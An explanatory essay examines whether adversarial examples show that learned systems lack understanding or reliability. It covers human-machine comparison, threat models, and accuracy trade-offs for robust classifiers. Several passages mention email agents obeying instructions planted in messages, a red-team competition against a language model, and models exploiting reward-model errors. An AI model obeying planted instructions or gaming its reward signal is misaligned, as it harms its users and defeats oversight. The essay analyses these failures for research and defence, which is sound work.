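Many people take results like the school bus labelled "ostrich" as proof that a learned system doesn't understand its task, or that nobody should rely on it. The argument has these steps:

1. The system gives wrong answers to inputs that a competent judge handles easily.
2. These failures are systematic, so anyone who knows how to look for them can produce more.
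3. If a system fails systematically on such inputs, its successes on other inputs come from something other than competence.
4. The system therefore does not understand its task, or people cannot rely on it.

The last step's conclusions about reliability and understanding need separate treatment, because either can exist without the other. A barcode scanner is very reliable but understands nothing, and an employee who understands email may still click on a phishing link.

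### Giving people and machines a fair test

The competent judge in the argument is usually a person, and comparing a machine with a person can be unfair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats, so they have some grasp of gravity but poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees don't speak English, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than his inability to speak.

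Firestone suggests three ways to make tests of machines fairer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, as Elsayed and colleagues did by blurring the networks' input. They can put the machine's limits on people, as Zhou and Firestone did by making people choose among a network's labels. Or they can give people and machines their own versions of the task. In one study, people recognised an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy fell abruptly when the patch shrank slightly, while the accuracy of networks fell gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and when another team chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy also fell abruptly.

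Some tests have been unfair to language models too. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Unfair tests explain only some failures. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen, so people who resist them haven't shown better judgement, but anyone can see the stickers on the stop sign. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, notes that removing fine detail from images stopped some early attacks, such as the panda labelled "gibbon", but not later ones that used nonsense images or visible swatches. Machines'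 greater sensitivity to detail therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### How systematic the failures are

Undefended image classifiers fit the second premise very well, because an attacker with full access can make them misclassify almost any photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes a separate statement by co-author Ian Goodfellow. He argues that errors matter for security when attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models, and that the share of all possible inputs a model gets wrong matters little. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny share of the allowed changes to an image, yet it fools most undefended models.

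The best language models fail less systematically. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, no participant in Gray Swan's competition beat Claude Opus 4.5. The premise that failures are systematic is therefore weaker for such an agent than for an undefended classifier.

### What a failure shows about competence

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. A competent system can therefore fail because something else interferes. In one of their examples, a model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" after a few processing steps, but reversed that order after more steps.

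A network can also contain a correct method and still give wrong answers. Researchers trained networks on addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The networks learned a general method, but answers they had memorised interfered with it. Their accuracy on new sums stayed low until later training removed the memorised answers.

This defence is weak because somebody can blame almost any failure on an obstacle. Language models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but their accuracy fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letters, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the part of the system that caused the failure is separate from the parts that produce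 its successes. They think the most direct way to find out is to look inside the model.

By this test, the two main explanations of adversarial examples have opposite implications. A network that fails because it fitted mislabelled training images, as Nakkiran's did, may have a sound method that a separate defect obscures. But if an attack alters the features that the network uses on ordinary photographs, no separate defect explains the failure, so the failure is good evidence of how the network gets its right answers.

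An email agent that obeys a stranger's message may have read the message correctly, so the failure doesn't show that it can't understand text. But an assistant's job includes knowing whose instructions to follow, and the agent is not fully competent at that.

Removing a cue from the input shows more directly whether a success depends on it. The test with stars and moons did this by moving the shapes, and the third premise is right in such cases.

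Some failures can't be explained by eyesight or a restricted choice of labels. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine did about as well as guessing. People learned to solve one of these problems from six examples, while the best network learned almost nothing from a million. But Wichmann and Geirhos warn against concluding from such results that no network can do a task, since a different design or training set might have worked.

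The third premise is too strong as a general rule. Wichmann and Geirhos say that researchers could collect distorted images on which people consistently do badly and networks do very well. If failing on these images were enough to show that a system's successes don't come from competence, it would show the same about human vision.

### Right by a standard that isn't ours

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network may tell cats from dogs by a faint texture that really does distinguish them. When an attacker adds cat texture to a picture of a dog, the network responds correctly to the texture but misidentifies the animal, which is what its users asked about.

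Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method can't be competent if it differs from the human one. In their example, a system that has memorised a long list of sums is not competent at addition, because it fails on new sums. One that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no person adds that way. Competence depends on how widely the method works. By that standard, the faint texture is a good guide to ordinary photographs but a bad guide to altered ones.

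Buckner suggests that networks may detect features that help with prediction but make no sense to people. He asks whether such features are real patterns or artefacts, which are by-products of how the network processes its input. For comparison, a photograph of a bright star often shows spikes that come from the telescope. Astronomers who know how telescopes work don't report the spikes as part of the star, and may even use them as a sign of its brightness, but nobody has a comparable theory of how deep networks work.

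The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile features can't all be quirks of a single network. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, and a feature can predict well within a collection without having much to do with the object. For example, the metal tokens on the X-rays were real and predictive, but they indicated which hospital had taken the X-ray rather than whether the patient had pneumonia.

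The question matters most where people can't check the answer by looking. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the preprint of Buckner's paper, mentions detecting planets around distant stars and predicting how proteins fold. Nobody can see at a glance how a protein folds, so there is no competent judge of the kind the first premise requires, and researchers have to check the predictions by measurement.

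A theory of artefacts would also have a practical use. According to HLRS's blog post *The strangest error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a machine's error "strange" if it runs completely counter to how people classify things. They hope such a theory could predict these errors. Engineers could then plan for them, whatever the errors showed about the machine's understanding.

### Whether it helps that people are fooled too

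A common reply is that people also fall for illusions, lies and tricks, and nobody concludes from this that they understand nothing. The reply has some force against critics who compare machines with people at their best. Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

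However, the reply defeats the inference to "no understanding" only if people and machines fail in similar ways. Researchers can measure this for ordinary mistakes with a number called error consistency. Let c be the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Then

error consistency = (c - e) / (1 - e)

If both observers are 80% accurate, the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of images, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Wichmann and Geirhos report a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on distorted images. Even for the best networks, error consistency with people was only about half that between two people. Newer networks may be closer to people.

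Deliberate attacks show a larger difference between people and ordinary networks, since it took much larger changes to make people misname an animal than it takes to fool a network. Robust networks are closer to people in this respect, so the reply that people are fooled too works better for them. For language models, the reply works for some failures but not others. A false claim may mislead both a person and a chatbot, but few people would hide a contract from their boss because a marketing email told them to.

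Being easily fooled is good evidence that a system doesn't classify or read as people do, but weaker evidence that it has no competence. The word "understanding" may be too coarse to describe the competence it does have. An image classifier, for example, can learn a lot about which textures go with which labels but very little about what a cat is.

The failures also undermine the habit of inferring general competence from one good performance when the performer is a machine. The inference works well between people, since someone who translates a contract well can probably also explain it. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that it is not justified for machines. A machine's success on one task may be weak evidence of how it will do on the next, even when nobody is trying to fool it.

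### Reliable under which conditions

An engineer deciding whether to install a system needs to know how often it will fail in its job and how bad the failures will be. Both depend on the conditions of use and on the threat model. Pointing out that people also make mistakes may help her choose between the system and a clerk, but it doesn't help her estimate the frequency or severity of the system's failures.

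Gilmer and colleagues examined the threat models behind research on small perturbations and looked for real situations that matched them. The table gives examples for each degree of freedom an attacker might have.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
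| Anything that seems normal to a person | A disguise worn past security guards and a face recognition camera |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of an illegal stream don't mind a cropped picture, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs even if nobody attacks it, because the wind sometimes knocks them down.

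Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker often doesn't need a perturbation. In what they call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Any classifier with errors on its test set is vulnerable to this, and a defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs makes the attack easier. They also tried crude attacks on one of the most robust classifiers of handwritten digits. When they could change the background but not the digit, the classifier got every image wrong. When they drew random lines across the image, they typically needed six tries to find an error.

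An engineer can work out when a robust model is worth its lower clean accuracy. Suppose a share q of inputs comes from attackers who stay within the model's limit, and all errors are equally bad. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

q > loss / (loss + gain)

where "loss" is the clean accuracy it gives up and "gain" is the robust accuracy it adds. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model gives up 1.10 points compared with the ordinary model and gains 73.71, so it is the better choice if more than 1.5% of inputs are attacks. The model with 32.24% provable robustness gives up about 50 points, so it would need more than 61%. For one older defence, Gilmer and colleagues cite a figure of 7.1%. These figures don't apply to attackers who ignore the limit, such as those who draw lines.

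Security can also come from outside the learned system. A voice assistant can announce every command it receives, so that users notice a command hidden in a television advertisement. A website can ban a user after one forbidden upload, which leaves little room for trial and error.

### When the worst case matters

A system's worst-case performance matters most when somebody wants the system to fail and can choose its inputs. It can matter as much under strong optimisation, even without a hostile person, as when a language model learns to exploit the errors of a reward model.

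When many copies of a system are identical, their errors happen together. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a different program, and each program has a 1% chance of failing after a scanner update. About ten hospitals will have a problem. If they all use the same program, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all thousand fail at once and a 99% chance that none do.

High average accuracy does little to make up for an irreversible error, such as deleting someone's only copy of a file.

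A program that sorts holiday photographs on a phone mainly needs to handle its owner's pictures, including tilted and dark ones. Nobody gains from fooling it, and the owner can quickly move a misfiled picture. Adversarial training could make the program worse, since Wichmann and Geirhos report that adversarially trained models do particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast images. If a social media company used the same network to block forbidden pictures, people would crop or draw on a picture until it got through, and the same accuracy might be far too low.

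A program that looks for tumours in scans usually gets its images from the hospital's own scanner. An outsider who wanted to alter them would need access to the hospital's computers, and could perhaps change the written diagnosis instead. A dishonest clinic that is paid for each treatment would have both a motive to alter the scans and the access to do it. For most hospitals, though, new scanners, different patients and shortcuts the program has learned are probably the greater danger. The harm from a mistake also depends on how the program is used. If it only decides which scans a doctor reads first, a missed tumour delays the diagnosis, but if it sends patients home without a doctor's opinion, the harm may be irreversible.

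An agent with access to email meets all the conditions that make the worst case important. Any stranger can send it text, attackers can search automatically for wording that fools it, other copies are likely to have the same weakness, and it may be able to send or delete messages. Its success rate on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use. The user can change these conditions, for example by letting it write drafts but not send them.

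All three products could run on one general-purpose model, which makes it hard to call the model itself reliable or unreliable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that a risk assessment starts with a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries, and should also cover foreseeable misuse. They say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a general-purpose model can do depends on its prompts and tools. They also say that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

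### Whether attacks predict failures without an attacker

A developer of the photo sorter might still care about attacks if they revealed weaknesses that matter in ordinary use. The best evidence that attacks can do this comes from a viewpoint study reviewed by Wichmann and Geirhos. Researchers searched for camera angles from which networks would misclassify an object, much as an attacker searches for a perturbation. Most of the networks scored below 20% on these views, compared with 70–80% on standard photographs, although people recognised the objects easily. Networks also misclassified real photographs that the researchers took from roughly the same angles, and anyone walking around a parked car could take such a picture by accident.

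Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, and others argue that such weaknesses matter even without a human attacker, because another AI system that optimises against a learned system may find the same errors. Reward models provide evidence for this. Weaknesses in email agents may also matter without an attacker, because an agent that obeys planted instructions might also obey a harmless forwarded message that tells somebody else to delete a file. None of the prompt-injection studies described here measured how often that happens.

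Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about ordinary use from results on small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and others originally chose small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions involved training directly on the toy problem, and they didn't carry over.

A classifier that is robust to small changes may ignore too much and give the same answer to images that show different things. Communications of the ACM reports that a team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found completely different images that led to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seemed more prone to this.

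Training on large datasets has improved robustness to distortion without ensuring robustness to attack. In the comparison of 52 networks, those trained on at least 14 million images came close to people on distorted pictures. Yet CLIP, one of the networks tested, still fails completely under attack when undefended. Robust accuracy is also a poor way to choose between undefended classifiers, because nearly all of them score 0%. Some ordinary failures involve no visible distortion. When researchers collected a new set of ImageNet photographs, closely following the original procedure, the networks' accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points.

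An attack probably predicts ordinary failures better if it uses changes that occur in everyday use, such as odd camera angles, than if it uses computed pixel patterns, which don't occur there. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing a model on whole families of changes left out of its training, such as rotations or added lines. To settle the dispute, researchers could attack many systems before release, follow them in ordinary use, and check whether the attack results predicted failures better than accuracy on unaltered inputs did.
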